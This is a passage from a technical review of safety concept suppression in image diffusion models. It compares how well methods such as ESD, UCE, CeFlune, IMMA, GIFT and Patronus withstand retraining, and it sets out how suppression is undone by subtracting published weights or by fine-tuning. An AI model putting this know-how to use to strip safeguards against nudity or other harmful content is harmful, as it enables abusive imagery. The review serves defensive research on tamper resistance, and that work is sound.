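After training on the most suggestive set, the rates with Modular LoRA were 8.5% for ESD and 2.3% for SDD. The ESD adapter still weakened on the most explicit group of prompts, where its rate rose from 8% to 19%, compared with 50% when the adapter stayed attached. For violent and otherwise harmful pictures, the rate averaged 48.7% with Modular LoRA and 66.6% with ordinary adapter training.

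The separate training did not seem to interfere with learning the new material. When Kim and colleagues taught the model particular subjects from a few photographs, similarity to the original subject was 0.735 with Modular LoRA and 0.731 with full fine-tuning. They tested Modular LoRA only on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and describe it as an intermediate solution.

The method suits a company that keeps its weights private and lets customers fine-tune through an online service. The company can train each customer's adapter on the base model and attach the suppression adapter before generating anything. Customers don't need to cooperate, because they never handle either set of weights.

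With an open-weight model, the user carries out the second and third steps. The second requires W₀, the unsuppressed base model. If the developer publishes only the merged weights W₀ + ΔW_safe, a well-meaning user has to train with the suppression in place. Publishing ΔW_safe as well would let the user subtract it and train on W₀. Any release that makes Modular LoRA possible therefore gives every user the unsuppressed model, and nothing forces them to reattach the adapter.

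For a model whose base weights are already public, like Stable Diffusion 1.4, that has no added downside, so Modular LoRA is a reasonable recommendation for users who want the suppression to last. Those users would still have to know about it, and so would people who share adapters. The sneaker experiment suggests that an adapter trained on a suppressed model can make nudity more likely when someone else loads it onto the base model, even if its creator used only harmless photographs.

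Some developers may prefer to put the suppression in a part of the system that users rarely fine-tune. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) puts it in the text encoder, and reports that the edited encoder also works with FLUX and with models that users have customized with adapters. Training only the image network would leave this encoder unchanged, and there would be nothing to detach or reattach. However, the image network would still be able to generate the concept, so a user could restore it by loading the original text encoder.

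## Does suppression survive someone trying to undo it?

Suppression usually does not survive, and undoing it often takes no training, because anyone who has the original weights can run those instead. Someone without them has to retrain the suppressed model. In the most direct published comparison, retraining brought back most or all of a suppressed painting style for five of six methods.

### Undoing suppression without training

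If a suppression adapter comes as a separate file, a user can disable it by not loading the file.

A merged adapter is harder to remove. Write W_pub for a layer as the developer publishes it, with the edit strength already included in ΔW:

W_pub = W₀ + ΔW

Anyone who knows two of the three matrices (W₀, ΔW and the merged weights) can compute the third, so merging protects the model only while both W₀ and ΔW stay private.

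The layer diag(2, 1), whose first coordinate stands for the concept, shows the difference. Adding a suppression adapter of diag(−2, 0) turns it into diag(0, 1). Someone who has only diag(0, 1) can't tell whether the first entry was originally 2, 5 or 0, and would have to find a useful value by training. Someone who also has the original layer or the adapter can restore the 2 exactly, with no loss of picture quality.

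If the base model is public, so is W₀. Publishing a suppressed version of Stable Diffusion 1.4 doesn't make the original unavailable, and withdrawing the original wouldn't remove the copies people have already downloaded. The suppression still affects people who use the new version without modifying it, but anyone who wants the concept can use the original instead.

If the base model and the merged model are both published, anyone can compute ΔW by subtracting the base weights from the merged weights. When the suppression was made by subtracting a hazardous adapter, ΔW is that adapter, apart from its sign and scale. Merging therefore hides the adapter only if the base model is unpublished.

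Most suppression experiments use models whose original weights are public. Their retraining results are best read as estimates of how well suppression would withstand retraining if the unsuppressed weights had never left the developer.

Another adapter of the same rank can always undo a low-rank suppression adapter completely. If the suppression adapter adds ΔW = BA, with rank r, then an adapter that adds −BA also has rank r and cancels it exactly. Someone who retrains the model doesn't know BA and might need a lot of training to get close to −BA, so the rank is a poor guide to the effort involved.

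### Six suppressed models, retrained

*Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* provides the most direct comparison and introduces a suppression method called CeFlune. CeFlune compares how parts of the network respond to the unwanted concept's name and to an empty prompt, then retrains only the parts whose responses differ in a particular way over the course of generation.

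The researchers used CeFlune and five other methods (ESD, SPM, UCE, AdvUnlearn and ConceptPrune) to suppress Van Gogh's style in Stable Diffusion 1.4. They then trained new adapters on the suppressed models to restore the style. AdvUnlearn trains the suppression against adversarial prompts, and ConceptPrune removes individual weights that respond to the concept.

The erasure rate is the percentage of pictures in which a classifier does not find the style. A higher rate means stronger suppression, and the unedited model scores 0%. The last column of the table is the fall in the rate divided by its starting value. The rates for ESD, SPM, UCE and ConceptPrune all ended between 1.5% and 18.5%, so that column gives a range for each.

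| Method | Erasure rate before retraining | Erasure rate after retraining | Share of suppression lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CeFlune | 99.0 | 0 | 100% |
| ESD | 90.0 | 1.5 to 18.5 | 79 to 98% |
| ConceptPrune | 74.5 | 1.5 to 18.5 | 75 to 98% |
| SPM | 53.5 | 1.5 to 18.5 | 65 to 97% |
| UCE | 43.5 | 1.5 to 18.5 | 57 to 97% |
| AdvUnlearn | 92.0 | 72.5 | 21% |

CeFlune suppressed Van Gogh's style best before retraining, but its erasure rate fell to 6.5% halfway through, and no suppression remained by the end. SPM and UCE started with weaker suppression, since the classifier found the style in about half of their pictures before any retraining.

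The classifier counts the style as present if Van Gogh is among its ten most likely artists. This makes the test strict for suppression but lenient for recovery, because a picture can count as a Van Gogh even when the classifier ranks several other painters higher. CeFlune's final 0% erasure rate therefore doesn't show that the retrained model imitates Van Gogh as well as the original did. The original model's erasure rate is also 0% because the researchers chose test prompts for which it produced the style five times out of five. Recovery could be weaker on less explicit prompts.

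AdvUnlearn's apparently strong result may be due to where it puts the suppression. It puts it in the text encoder, whereas the new adapters changed only the image network, so the retraining never touched the component that held the suppression. With the other methods, retraining could act on the suppressed network directly. The comparison therefore can't show whether AdvUnlearn's training makes suppression more durable or whether the difference comes from its location.

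In the experiments with ordinary further training, UCE kept suppressed celebrities below 1% after fine-tuning on pictures of other people. Here, with training on the suppressed concept itself, it lost more than half of its suppression, and possibly nearly all of it. The concepts and measures differ, but a developer can't assume that a method that withstands training on harmless data will also withstand deliberate retraining on the concept it suppresses.

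Resistance to hostile inputs was also a poor guide to whether suppression would survive retraining. The CeFlune paper also tested nine suppressed models with five attacks that leave the weights unchanged and search for a prompt, picture or starting noise that brings the concept back. CeFlune did best, with an average attack success rate of 23.7%, compared with 30.1% for AdvUnlearn and 52.7% for ESD, but it lost its suppression entirely when the researchers retrained the model. The attack averages cover six concepts and the retraining only one, so the ranking might change with more data.

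The paper suggests that restoring a concept may be useful when the requirement to erase it changes, and that future methods should allow for such changes. For instance, a painter might license a style that a developer had suppressed. However, a developer who has kept W₀ can go back to it and doesn't need suppression that retraining can reverse. Reversible suppression would mainly benefit users who have only the suppressed model and have since obtained permission, but with open weights it benefits users without permission equally.

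This test covered one style, one U-Net model and one kind of retraining. It also used the original model to produce the training pictures. Someone trying to undo the suppression would not have that model if the base weights were unpublished, which is the situation that matters most to a developer. However, *Concept Score Relearning* (Tae, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also found that retraining can restore erased concepts, in both Stable Diffusion 1.4 and FLUX.1 [dev], so a newer architecture is not a defence in itself.

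### What a fair test needs

Researchers who study language models have the same difficulty comparing results. *TamperBench* (2026) notes that studies of tamper resistance differ in their attacks, their assumptions about the attacker and their measures of success. It provides a common set of tests and applies nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight language models. There doesn't seem to be a widely used equivalent for suppressed image models. A fair test would need at least a stated budget, several kinds of retraining, a check of image quality after recovery, and a control model that was never trained on the concept.

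Someone with enough data and computing power can teach a model almost anything, so a claim that suppression survives retraining means little unless it states how much retraining was tried. It should give the number of pictures, the length of training and the number of different settings tried. The number of settings is easy to forget, but one failed attempt to undo the suppression is much weaker evidence than fifty. The amount of retraining varies so much in the language-model literature that *Deep Ignorance* (2025) could make only a rough comparison with earlier work, some of which trained for much longer than necessary.

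Measuring suppression throughout retraining is therefore better than measuring it only at the end. The CeFlune test does this well, with a clear budget and a curve that shows how early the suppression failed. But it stops with AdvUnlearn still at 72.5%, so we can't tell whether more training would have brought the rate down to zero.

The AdvUnlearn result shows why testing one kind of retraining is not enough. A fair comparison of suppression methods would retrain each component that could hold the suppression, with adapters and with full fine-tuning, and report the worst result for each method. It should also vary the training data. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) retrained a language model separately on the forgotten material, on material it was supposed to retain and on unrelated material. A similar test on image models would allow a direct comparison between ordinary further training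 and deliberate attempts to undo the suppression. Current results for the two come from different papers, which use different concepts and classifiers.

A model can resist relearning because it no longer produces usable images. In *UNO*, Mandal and Gottwald (2025) used several methods to remove the digit 1 from small generators of handwritten digits, then tried to teach it again. The model treated with gradient ascent didn't relearn the digit at all, which is the best possible score for resistance, but the treatment had already raised its FID from 20.7 to 612 and made its pictures unrecognizable.

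Suppression keeps some of its value if the concept returns after retraining only as a crude likeness, even if a classifier detects it every time. The CeFlune paper reports CLIP scores for its suppressed models but not for the models retrained on Van Gogh, so the table above doesn't show how convincing their imitations are.

When a style comes back after retraining, the model may have kept its old knowledge or learned the style afresh from the new pictures. The outputs can look the same in both cases, but comparing them with those of a control model that never knew the style can help tell the two apart.

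Fresh learning is a serious possibility for painting styles. In *Opt-In Art*, Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024) built an image model with Stable Diffusion 1.4's architecture and trained it on about nine million captioned photographs. They filtered out paintings and drawings, and replaced the usual text encoder with one trained only on text. They checked 10,000 of the remaining images by hand and found no paintings and about 70 images with other kinds of art, mostly sculptures, logos and installations.

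They then trained adapters for 17 artists, using 9 to 50 paintings for each. When the adapters were used to restyle existing pictures, human judges rated the results about as highly as those from the same kind of adapter on Stable Diffusion 1.4, which was trained on a great deal of art. For pictures generated from text, 76.2% of participants preferred the photograph-trained model with its adapter to Stable Diffusion 1.4 prompted with the artist's name, so people can prefer a style newly learned through an adapter to one learned in a model's original training.

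The return of Van Gogh's style in the CeFlune test therefore does not prove that the old knowledge survived. The speed of the return suggests that it did, but a model that had never seen a painting might have learned the style just as fast. Giving such a model the same amount of training on the same pictures would settle this.

Mandal and Gottwald did use a control of this kind. They trained a model from scratch without the unwanted data, gave it and the suppressed models the same brief retraining, and computed

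recovery ratio = (increase in the suppressed model's rate) / (increase in the control's rate)

where the rate is the share of generated pictures that show the unwanted content. If the suppressed model's rate rises by 60 percentage points and the control's by 40, the ratio is 1.5.

| Suppressed content | Recovery ratio |
|---|---|
| The digit 1 (leaving out gradient ascent) | 0.26 to 0.32 |
| Male faces | 1.33 to 1.53 |

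With faces, the suppressed models recovered the content faster than the control learned it under all four methods, which is good evidence that the knowledge was still there. With digits, the suppressed models recovered the content more slowly than the control learned it. Mandal and Gottwald take this as a sign of successful unlearning, but the control doesn't know the digit either, so missing knowledge alone should give a ratio of about 1. A ratio of 0.3 suggests that the suppression made the digit harder to learn or damaged the model in some other way.

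These are single runs with 128 pictures per measurement, so the differences between methods within each row mean little. The models are also small and take no text prompts. Mandal and Gottwald ran a larger experiment on a diffusion transformer but left out the control, because training one from scratch would have cost too much. They say ESD was particularly resistant to relearning there but give no figures. That is hard to reconcile with the CeFlune test, where ESD's erasure rate fell from 90% to 18.5% or less.

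The compute needed to train a control model is an obstacle, but not always a decisive one. Ren and colleagues needed about 11,400 GPU-hours for their photograph-trained model, compared with the 150,000 they cite for Stable Diffusion 1.4. Their model could already serve as an approximate control for painting styles, though it differs from Stable Diffusion in its text encoder and amount of training data. For nudity, the nearest candidate would be a model trained on filtered data. Filtering may leave some of the concept in, however, since Stable Diffusion 2.0 was trained on filtered data and still generates exposed body parts.

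A restored concept does the same harm whether the model retained it or learned it afresh, but the two cases call for different responses. If a suppressed model relearns a concept much faster than the control, more thorough removal could slow recovery. If both learn it equally fast, removing any remaining traces wouldn't help, and the developer would have to make the learning itself harder or rely on measures outside the weights.

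Lu and colleagues found that one test is not enough to tell whether a model has lost a concept or merely steers away from it. With a method called STEREO, the concept appeared in 3.7% of pictures under adversarial prompts, but in 21.2% when the suppressed model finished a picture that the original model had begun. Retraining alongside a control would add a different kind of evidence. ESD seems mainly to steer away from a concept, so an ESD model might relearn it faster than a model with a subtracted adapter would, but this is an untested guess.

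### The evidence on low-rank suppression

SPM is the only low-rank suppression adapter among the six methods in the CeFlune test. It began with an erasure rate of 53.5% and lost at least 65% of that. This result is little evidence of how a strong suppression adapter would fare, because SPM's suppression was weak to start with. The test is also not evidence that low rank is the main problem, since ESD and ConceptPrune, which alter the model's own weights, ended in the same range.

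Other studies have used harmless pictures to retrain models suppressed with low-rank adapters, including the ESD and SDD adapters in Kim and colleagues' experiments. Mandal and Gottwald suggest low-rank versions of their own methods but leave them to future work. The direct evidence on whether low-rank suppression withstands deliberate retraining is therefore limited to one adapter and one painting style, tested without a control or a check of image quality.

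## Can suppression be trained to resist being undone?

Developers can train a model to resist having its suppression undone, but the published methods mostly delay the suppressed concept's return, and some make the model worse at harmless tasks. The usual approach is resistance training, which some papers call immunization. Before release, developers simulate later attempts to fine-tune the concept back in and adjust the weights until those attempts fail.

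### Training against a simulated fine-tuner

Write L_c(θ) for the error that a model with weights θ makes on pictures of the unwanted concept, and L_h(θ) for its error on harmless pictures. Someone who takes one training step of size λ on the concept ends up with the weights

θ_c = θ − λ∇L_c(θ)

and someone who takes one step on harmless pictures ends up with

θ_h = θ − λ∇L_h(θ)

The developer wants the first person to fail and the second to succeed, so a natural objective is

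minimize over θ: L_suppress(θ) − μ L_c(θ_c) + ν L_h(θ_h)

The first term keeps the concept suppressed in the released model, and μ and ν set the weight of the other two terms. The optimization has two levels because θ_c and θ_h are themselves results of training. An inner loop computes them, often over several steps, and an outer loop changes θ. One round goes as follows:

1. The training program copies the current weights and fine-tunes the copy on pictures of the concept, which the developer therefore has to possess.
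2. It measures the copy's error on other pictures of the concept.
3. It fine-tunes a second copy on harmless pictures and measures that copy's error on harmless pictures.
4. It discards both copies and changes the original weights in the direction that would have raised the first error and lowered the second.

Four published methods (IMMA, meta-unlearning, GIFT and Patronus) leave out the last term of the objective, which directly trains the model so that harmless fine-tuning still works.

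A toy example shows how two models can suppress a concept equally well at release but differ in how easily they relearn it. Suppose a model draws the concept with strength ab, the product of two weights, the base model's strength is 2, and the error is ½(ab − 2)². If b = 0, the model doesn't draw the concept, whatever a is. From there, a fine-tuning step of size 0.25 raises b to 0.5a, making the strength 0.5a². The outer loop can therefore leave the fine-tuner with a larger error by lowering a. The table compares a model with a = 1 to one in which resistance training has lowered a to 0.1.

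| Fine-tuning steps | Strength, starting from a = 1 | Strength, starting from a = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 1.62 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 2.00 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 1.95 |

After five steps the resistant model still looks safe, but after ten it draws the concept almost at full strength, so a test that stopped at five would miss the recovery. If harmless pictures also depend on a, the resistance weakens them too unless training compensates elsewhere.

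### IMMA

Zheng and Yeh, in *IMMA* (2024), use only the middle term of the objective. Their inner loop fine-tunes on one batch of concept pictures, and their outer loop, which changes only the cross-attention layers, raises the resulting model's error on another batch. Running the inner fine-tuning to completion in every round would take too much compute, so they take one step per round and continue the simulated fine-tuning from where the previous round stopped. When they restarted it each round instead, the finished model could still learn the target.

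They first tested IMMA on Stable Diffusion 1.4 models in which ESD had suppressed one of ten objects. They retrained each model with a low-rank adapter on 20 pictures of the object, different from the 20 they had used for the defence. The figures are the percentage of pictures in which a classifier recognized the object.

| Suppressed object | After ESD | Retrained without IMMA | Retrained with IMMA |
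|---|---|---|---|
| French horn | 0.2 | 80.2 | 0.4 |
| Church | 5.6 | 73.4 | 11.8 |
| Garbage truck | 3.0 | 40.8 | 7.6 |
| Average of ten | 1.3 | 45.5 | 2.2 |

This is strong resistance to one kind of retraining, but average accuracy on the nine objects that were supposed to stay fell from 70.6% to 49.3%. In the model protected against garbage trucks, it fell from 63.8% to 25.5%. Zheng and Yeh acknowledge this loss as a limitation.

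The effect on nudity was much smaller. In pictures made after retraining, a detector found about 60% fewer exposed body parts than in the base model's pictures when IMMA had not been used, and about 80% fewer when it had. IMMA thus roughly halved the amount that remained after retraining. For painting styles, IMMA lowered the similarity between the relearned pictures and the artist's work by 5.5% when measured with CLIP and by 23% when measured with DINO, another model for comparing images. All 30 people surveyed found the pictures from the unprotected models closer to the originals.

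Zheng and Yeh also tried to stop a model from learning new subjects, such as a particular car or purse, from a few photographs. IMMA lowered the DINO similarity between generated images and the subject by 37% on average for textual inversion. For DreamBooth, which fine-tunes the model to associate a new word with the subject, the reduction was 28% with an adapter and 12% without one. For a chair and a lighthouse, DreamBooth without an adapter worked slightly better on the protected model than on the unprotected one.

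The IMMA paper reports that the model can still learn other subjects, but its measure can't fully support this. The measure takes the similarity between pictures made with and without IMMA, and calculates how much lower it is for the target than for harmless subjects. If the similarity is 0.5 for harmless subjects and 0.25 for the target, the score is (0.5 − 0.25)/0.5, or 50%. That counts as a good result, even though IMMA has changed the harmless pictures a lot too. A good score shows that IMMA impairs the learning of harmless subjects less than the learning of the target, but the impairment could still be severe.

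### Making relearning damage the model

Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models*, want retraining on the concept to damage related harmless knowledge too. A model that no longer draws nudity still knows how to draw skin, for example, and this makes nudity easier to relearn. They add the following loss to an ordinary suppression method such as ESD:

L_meta = −L_c(θ_c) − ζ[L_h(θ_c) − L_h(θ)]

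The first part raises the error on the concept after simulated retraining. The bracket is the amount by which that retraining raises the error on harmless pictures, and ζ sets how much this damage counts. For a small step the loss is approximately

−L_c(θ) + λ‖g_c‖² + λζ g_c·g

where g_c and g are again the gradients of the error on the concept and on harmless pictures. Reducing ‖g_c‖² makes relearning start slowly, as lowering a did in the toy model. Reducing g_c·g until it is negative makes the two gradients point in opposing directions, so that each step towards the concept makes harmless pictures worse.

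This could also help against ordinary further training, since a positive g_c·g is one explanation for why suppressed concepts return by accident. However, Gao and colleagues treat several inner steps as one larger step, an approximation that holds only near the released weights and becomes less accurate as fine-tuning moves the weights further away.

The meta-unlearning paper tested its method on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and Stable Diffusion XL, adding it to several unlearning methods, including ESD, SDD and UCE. The simulated fine-tuning used pictures generated by the Stable Diffusion models, while the real retraining used pictures from FLUX.1. This makes the test more convincing, because a real user's pictures would also differ from the developer's. The paper's examples show cartoon characters and artists' styles after 100 steps of retraining, which is a fairly short run.

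Aladawi and colleagues object that fine-tuning for a harmless purpose could also set off this damage, if the training pictures push the weights in much the same direction as the concept. Medical drawings might do this if the concept is nudity.

ResAlign, introduced in *Towards Resilient Safety-Driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-Tuning* (2025), also aims to make suppression withstand later fine-tuning. *SPQR* (2025), a benchmark for safety after harmless adaptation, cites ResAlign, but the experiments on GIFT, Patronus and projected gradients don't include it as a comparison.

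### Resistance without a simulated attacker

Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues (2025), in *GIFT*, set out to resist retraining with less collateral damage than IMMA. GIFT alternates between two kinds of training step, but neither imitates an attacker. One step trains the whole U-Net on harmless pictures with the usual objective. The other makes the cross-attention layers worse at the concept by minimizing

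L_resist = −L_c + β L_noise

L_noise is the squared difference between the network's internal activations on concept pictures and random noise with the same mean and variance. The idea comes from a defence for language models. A model's output can't contain more information about its input than the layers before it do, but it can contain less, so the output can be useless while earlier layers still hold what fine-tuning needs to restore the concept. Raising the output error alone may therefore leave the concept easy to recover, which is why L_noise acts on the earlier layers directly.

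Abdalla and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why alternating should preserve harmless pictures. If a harmless step of size s_h comes before a resistance step of size s_r, the combined change is approximately

−s_h ∇L_h − s_r ∇L_resist + s_h s_r H∇L_h

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of L_resist. They credit the last term with coordinating the two goals. But any training that alternates between two losses produces such a term, and it is small when the steps are small. The harmless training itself probably does more of the work.

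Abdalla and colleagues tested 26 objects, ten painting styles and explicit content on Stable Diffusion 1.5, mostly by retraining with DreamBooth. An ESD model had regained Van Gogh's style by step 100. With GIFT, the style did not return until about step 600, after which the model began to reproduce its training pictures and ignore the prompt. Given a prompt for a cat in Van Gogh's style, it produced something close to a training picture, with no cat. Abdalla and colleagues count this as success because the model couldn't apply the style to new subjects. That is reasonable for a painting style, but the model was clearly learning again.

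Abdalla and colleagues also tested IMMA, which gives some outside evidence on it. Models with IMMA produced only noise when retrained on Van Gogh, so the resistance held. However, they also became much worse at learning harmless subjects, whereas models with GIFT learned them about as well as unprotected ones. On explicit content, IMMA alone blocked relearning, but IMMA combined with ESD neither blocked it nor preserved the ability to learn harmless material. This is hard to reconcile with the results of Zheng and Yeh, who also applied IMMA to ESD models. Abdalla and colleagues present their results as graphs and sample pictures, so the size of the disagreement is hard to judge.

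One result in the GIFT paper goes against the usual pattern of ordinary further training. Training a GIFT-treated model for another 1,000 steps on a harmless prompt about a barn and mountains improved its harmless pictures and also seemed to strengthen its resistance to explicit retraining. The paper doesn't explain why, and one prompt is too little to show that harmless training is safe for GIFT models in general.

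### Varying the simulated fine-tuner

In *PATRONUS*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2025) protect both the U-Net and the decoder, the part of the autoencoder that turns a finished latent into a picture. They first train the decoder to return a blank picture for latents of explicit images and to decode other latents normally. The decoder never receives the prompt, so unusual wording can't bypass it directly. It works like an output filter, but a user can't remove it by deleting a line of code.

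They then use two-level training to make both parts resist retraining. The inner loop fine-tunes a copy for 20 steps, with an optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes), a learning rate and a batch size chosen at random each time. Training was hard to make converge when the outer loop maximized the copy's error, so it instead minimizes the difference between the copy's output and a fixed target of zeros, summed over the inner steps. To save memory, it computes the gradient at the fine-tuned weights and applies it to the original weights, without tracing how the inner steps depended on the original weights. A separate loss preserves harmless pictures.

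Before any retraining, Patronus suppressed explicit content well. Li and colleagues generated five pictures for each of 931 sexual prompts. Human evaluators judged at least one picture unsafe for 3% of the prompts with Patronus, 9% with ESD and 40% with unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4. On harmless prompts, Patronus had an FID of 23.6, compared with 23.4 for the unmodified model.

They then retrained the U-Nets on 200 explicit pictures with captions. The CLIP score between explicit prompts and ESD's pictures rose above 32 almost immediately. The score for Patronus stayed around 17.5 over 500 steps, close to the 15 to 16 that a black picture would score.

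Li and colleagues also report that attackers with fewer than 2,000 pictures and 500 retraining steps could not break the defence. With more, the model occasionally produced unsafe pictures again. They estimate that attacking Patronus takes ten times as much data and 25 times as much computation as attacking existing defences. This is a real improvement, but a determined attacker could still collect 2,000 pictures.

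Li and colleagues also attacked each part separately, assuming the attacker had already restored the other. They tried five optimizers, five learning rates and, for the U-Net, adapters with ranks from 8 to 256. They rely heavily on training error, arguing that an attacker can't generate usable explicit pictures if the error stays well above the base model's. This evidence is indirect, and the error was sometimes still falling when the measurements stopped. In one set of decoder runs, it fell from 0.41 to 0.019 in 50 steps; the original decoder's error was about 0.003.

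The design goals of Patronus include generating good harmless pictures, but not being able to learn from harmless fine-tuning. An illustrator who wanted to adapt the model to her own drawings would have to test whether it could still learn them.

### Restricting the direction of the edit

Aladawi and colleagues take a geometric approach. They train a suppressed model a little further, which they call hardening, but allow only changes that don't affect a set of reference concepts. These concepts look like the suppressed one. When the target is a golf ball, for example, they include ping-pong balls, pearls and eggs.

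For each layer, they record the inputs r that occur while the model draws the reference concepts and add them up in a matrix C = Σ rᵀr, with each r as a row. They keep the main directions of C, enough to cover a share γ of the total, and build a matrix P that projects onto those directions. Each hardening step then replaces the layer's gradient G with

G − GP

This removes the part of the update that would change the layer's response to inputs in those directions.

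In the two-coordinate example from the discussion of subtraction, the concept was (1, 0) and a related painter was (0.6, 0.8). Suppose an update would change the first row of the layer by (−1, 0), weakening its response to both. With the related painter as the reference, the projected update is (−0.64, 0.48). This still lowers the response to the concept by 0.64, but changes the response to the related painter by −0.64 × 0.6 + 0.48 × 0.8 = 0. In a real network, related concepts are only approximately protected, because γ is below 1 and some of the reference inputs lie outside the protected directions.

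The projection restricts only the developer's own 100 hardening steps, so it doesn't guarantee that later fine-tuning can't undo the suppression, as Aladawi and colleagues say it does. A later user fine-tunes without any projection and can change the weights in any direction, so whether hardening helps has to be tested by experiment.

They tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 with George and colleagues' sequence of ten harmless concepts and their criterion for a concept's return, which includes a 30% detection threshold. They checked the model at ten checkpoints, C0 to C9. Each arrow in the table points from the unhardened model to the hardened one.

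| Method and target | Detected before fine-tuning (%) | Highest rate during fine-tuning (%) | Checkpoint of return |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-u, Van Gogh | about 5 | 71.4 → 28.6 | C6 → none |
| ESD-u, golf ball | about 5 | 75.0 → 40.0 | C1 → C4 |
| ESD-x, Van Gogh | about 5 | 19 → 14 | none → none |
| ESD-x, golf ball | about 5 | 55.0 → not given | C4 → C4 |
| UCE, Van Gogh | 11 | 24 → 14 | none → none |
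| UCE, golf ball | 80 | 95 → 95 | never suppressed |
| Receler, Van Gogh | 0 | 0 → 0 | none → none |
| Receler, golf ball | about 5 | 20 → 25 | none → none |

The clearest gains from hardening are for ESD-u. Hardening did not change when golf balls returned after ESD-x, whatever the value of γ or the choice of reference concepts. UCE's 95% for golf balls can't be used to judge whether hardening preserves suppression, because UCE had not suppressed golf balls to begin with. Receler's suppression already lasted without hardening.

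The "none" for Van Gogh after ESD-u also needs some care, because the hardened model peaked at 28.6%, just below the 30% threshold and well above the 5% it started from. More than a quarter of the pictures at that checkpoint showed the style, so Aladawi and colleagues' description of "complete protection" is too strong.

The results also depended on γ. For Van Gogh, values of 0.5 and 0.7 prevented a return by the paper's criterion, while 0.3 and 0.9 only delayed it to C8. For golf balls, resistance was strongest at 0.9. Reference concepts that looked similar to the target gave more protection than ones from the same category. When the references were other sports balls, such as tennis balls and basketballs, golf balls returned at C2 instead of C4.

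The experiments lack a control model trained for the same 100 extra steps without projection. For ESD models, hardening continues ESD's own training, so some of the gain could come from the additional suppression alone. The dependence on γ suggests that the projection contributes, but a direct comparison would show how much.

Aladawi and colleagues also compared hardening with meta-unlearning, both applied on top of ESD-u. With meta-unlearning, Van Gogh's style peaked at 35.2% and returned at C7, while golf balls peaked at 22.5% and never returned. They conclude that hardening suits styles and meta-unlearning suits objects, and again attribute this to how the network stores each. The two methods' results for golf balls differ considerably, but their peaks for Van Gogh are fairly close (28.6% with hardening and 35.2% with meta-unlearning), though they fall on either side of the threshold.

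Hardening took about 6 minutes and 12 gigabytes of video memory, compared with about 2 hours and more than 40 gigabytes for meta-unlearning. The paper calls its tests attacks, but all of them used harmless pictures. They show how hardening affects ordinary further training, but its effect on deliberate re-adaptation remains untested. They also don't show how well a hardened model learns the new harmless concepts.

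### Longer training

GIFT weakens after step 600, and Patronus weakens beyond its budget. Both results fit the toy model, in which resistance delays relearning but does not prevent it. IMMA may be especially vulnerable because its inner loop takes only one step per round.

*Beyond User-Side Defenses* (Kang, Park and Ahn, 2026) directly tested the effect of the inner loop's length in a related problem. Artists can add faint changes to a picture before publishing it so that image models can't edit it properly. The study trained the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion 2.1 to support this protection, then retrained it to remove the new behaviour. It measured protection by how much edits of a protected picture differ from edits of the original. An unmodified model scores 0.225. The last column shows how faithfully the model reproduces ordinary pictures, where higher is better.

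| Training | Protection at release | Protection after 20 epochs of retraining | Fidelity (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No resistance training | 0.751 | 0.118 | 30.9 |
| Short inner loop | 0.764 | 0.107 | 29.8 |
| Long inner loop | 0.743 | 0.622 | 25.7 |

With the short inner loop of three to five steps, the protection was gone within one epoch (one pass through the training pictures). In the long version, Kang and colleagues also simulated a longer attack once per epoch, recorded how far it had moved the weights, and started the short loop from there. This helped a great deal, though a second run retained only 0.495, and ordinary pictures lost noticeable quality. They describe their result as a delay, not security. The retraining they tried changed only the encoder and wasn't designed to defeat their defence, so a better-informed attacker might need less time.

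Their task differs from concept suppression, so the result may not carry over exactly, but it is a good reason to distrust claims of resistance based on a short inner loop and a short test.

### Other attacks and other evaluators

Tests with different kinds of retraining are encouraging but limited. Zheng and Yeh show pictures in which IMMA trained against DreamBooth also blocks textual inversion, and vice versa. Abdalla and colleagues show one successful test of GIFT against a low-rank adapter. Patronus has the widest range of tests, but its adapter results are only training errors. The experiments on all three methods used Stable Diffusion models with a U-Net, so resistance training for concept suppression in FLUX remains largely untested.

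Outside evaluation is also scarce. The outside results for IMMA come from the developers of GIFT, and those for meta-unlearning from the developers of projected-gradient hardening. Both groups were comparing an older method with their own. GIFT, Patronus and projected-gradient hardening appear to have no outside evaluation yet.

Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) found in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that two comparable defences for language models failed against simple methods that need no fine-tuning. Those methods get past refusals, and most suppressed image models have no equivalent to refusals (the blank pictures from Patronus come closest), so the result doesn't transfer directly. But the underlying problem could well transfer. The language models still held harmful knowledge, and training them to resist fine-tuning did not stop people from reaching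 it in other ways. An ESD model also keeps much of what it needs to draw a suppressed concept, as textual inversion shows. A resistance-trained image model therefore needs testing against hostile prompts and textual inversion as well as retraining.

### Low-rank suppression

None of these methods specifically protects a low-rank edit. They have been applied to whole models or to methods such as ESD and UCE, which alter the model's own weights. The closest case is Receler, whose small adapters already withstood harmless training before hardening, and hardening did not make them more resistant. Nobody seems to have tried hardening a model with a subtracted adapter.

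Resistance training is pointless for a suppression adapter in a separate file. A developer would first have to merge the adapter into the base model, and could then train the merged weights to resist being undone. This training might change the weights in more directions than the adapter did, in which case another adapter of the same rank could no longer restore the base model exactly. But an attacker only needs a model that draws the suppressed concept well enough.

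Another option is to train resistance into the adapter itself by letting the outer loop change only the matrices A and B. The resulting adapter would be small and easy to merge, but it would have only r directions per layer for suppressing the concept, slowing relearning and preserving harmless pictures, and no experiment shows whether that is enough. For users who want to keep the suppression, Modular LoRA from Kim and colleagues, which detaches the adapter during fine-tuning, is simpler and better supported by evidence.

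Like merging, resistance training can't help if people can get the unsuppressed weights elsewhere. Kang and colleagues explicitly assume that they can't, and use a public model just as a stand-in for one released only in its protected form.

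## Can these methods be built and tested for illegal images?

Developers can build some suppression methods for child sexual abuse material (CSAM), but they usually can't test them directly, because doing so would produce illegal images. The problem is most pressing for open models. *Position* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the child safety organisation Thorn and Carnegie Mellon University, reports that most AI-generated abuse material derives from open-source models.

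### What a developer can lawfully build

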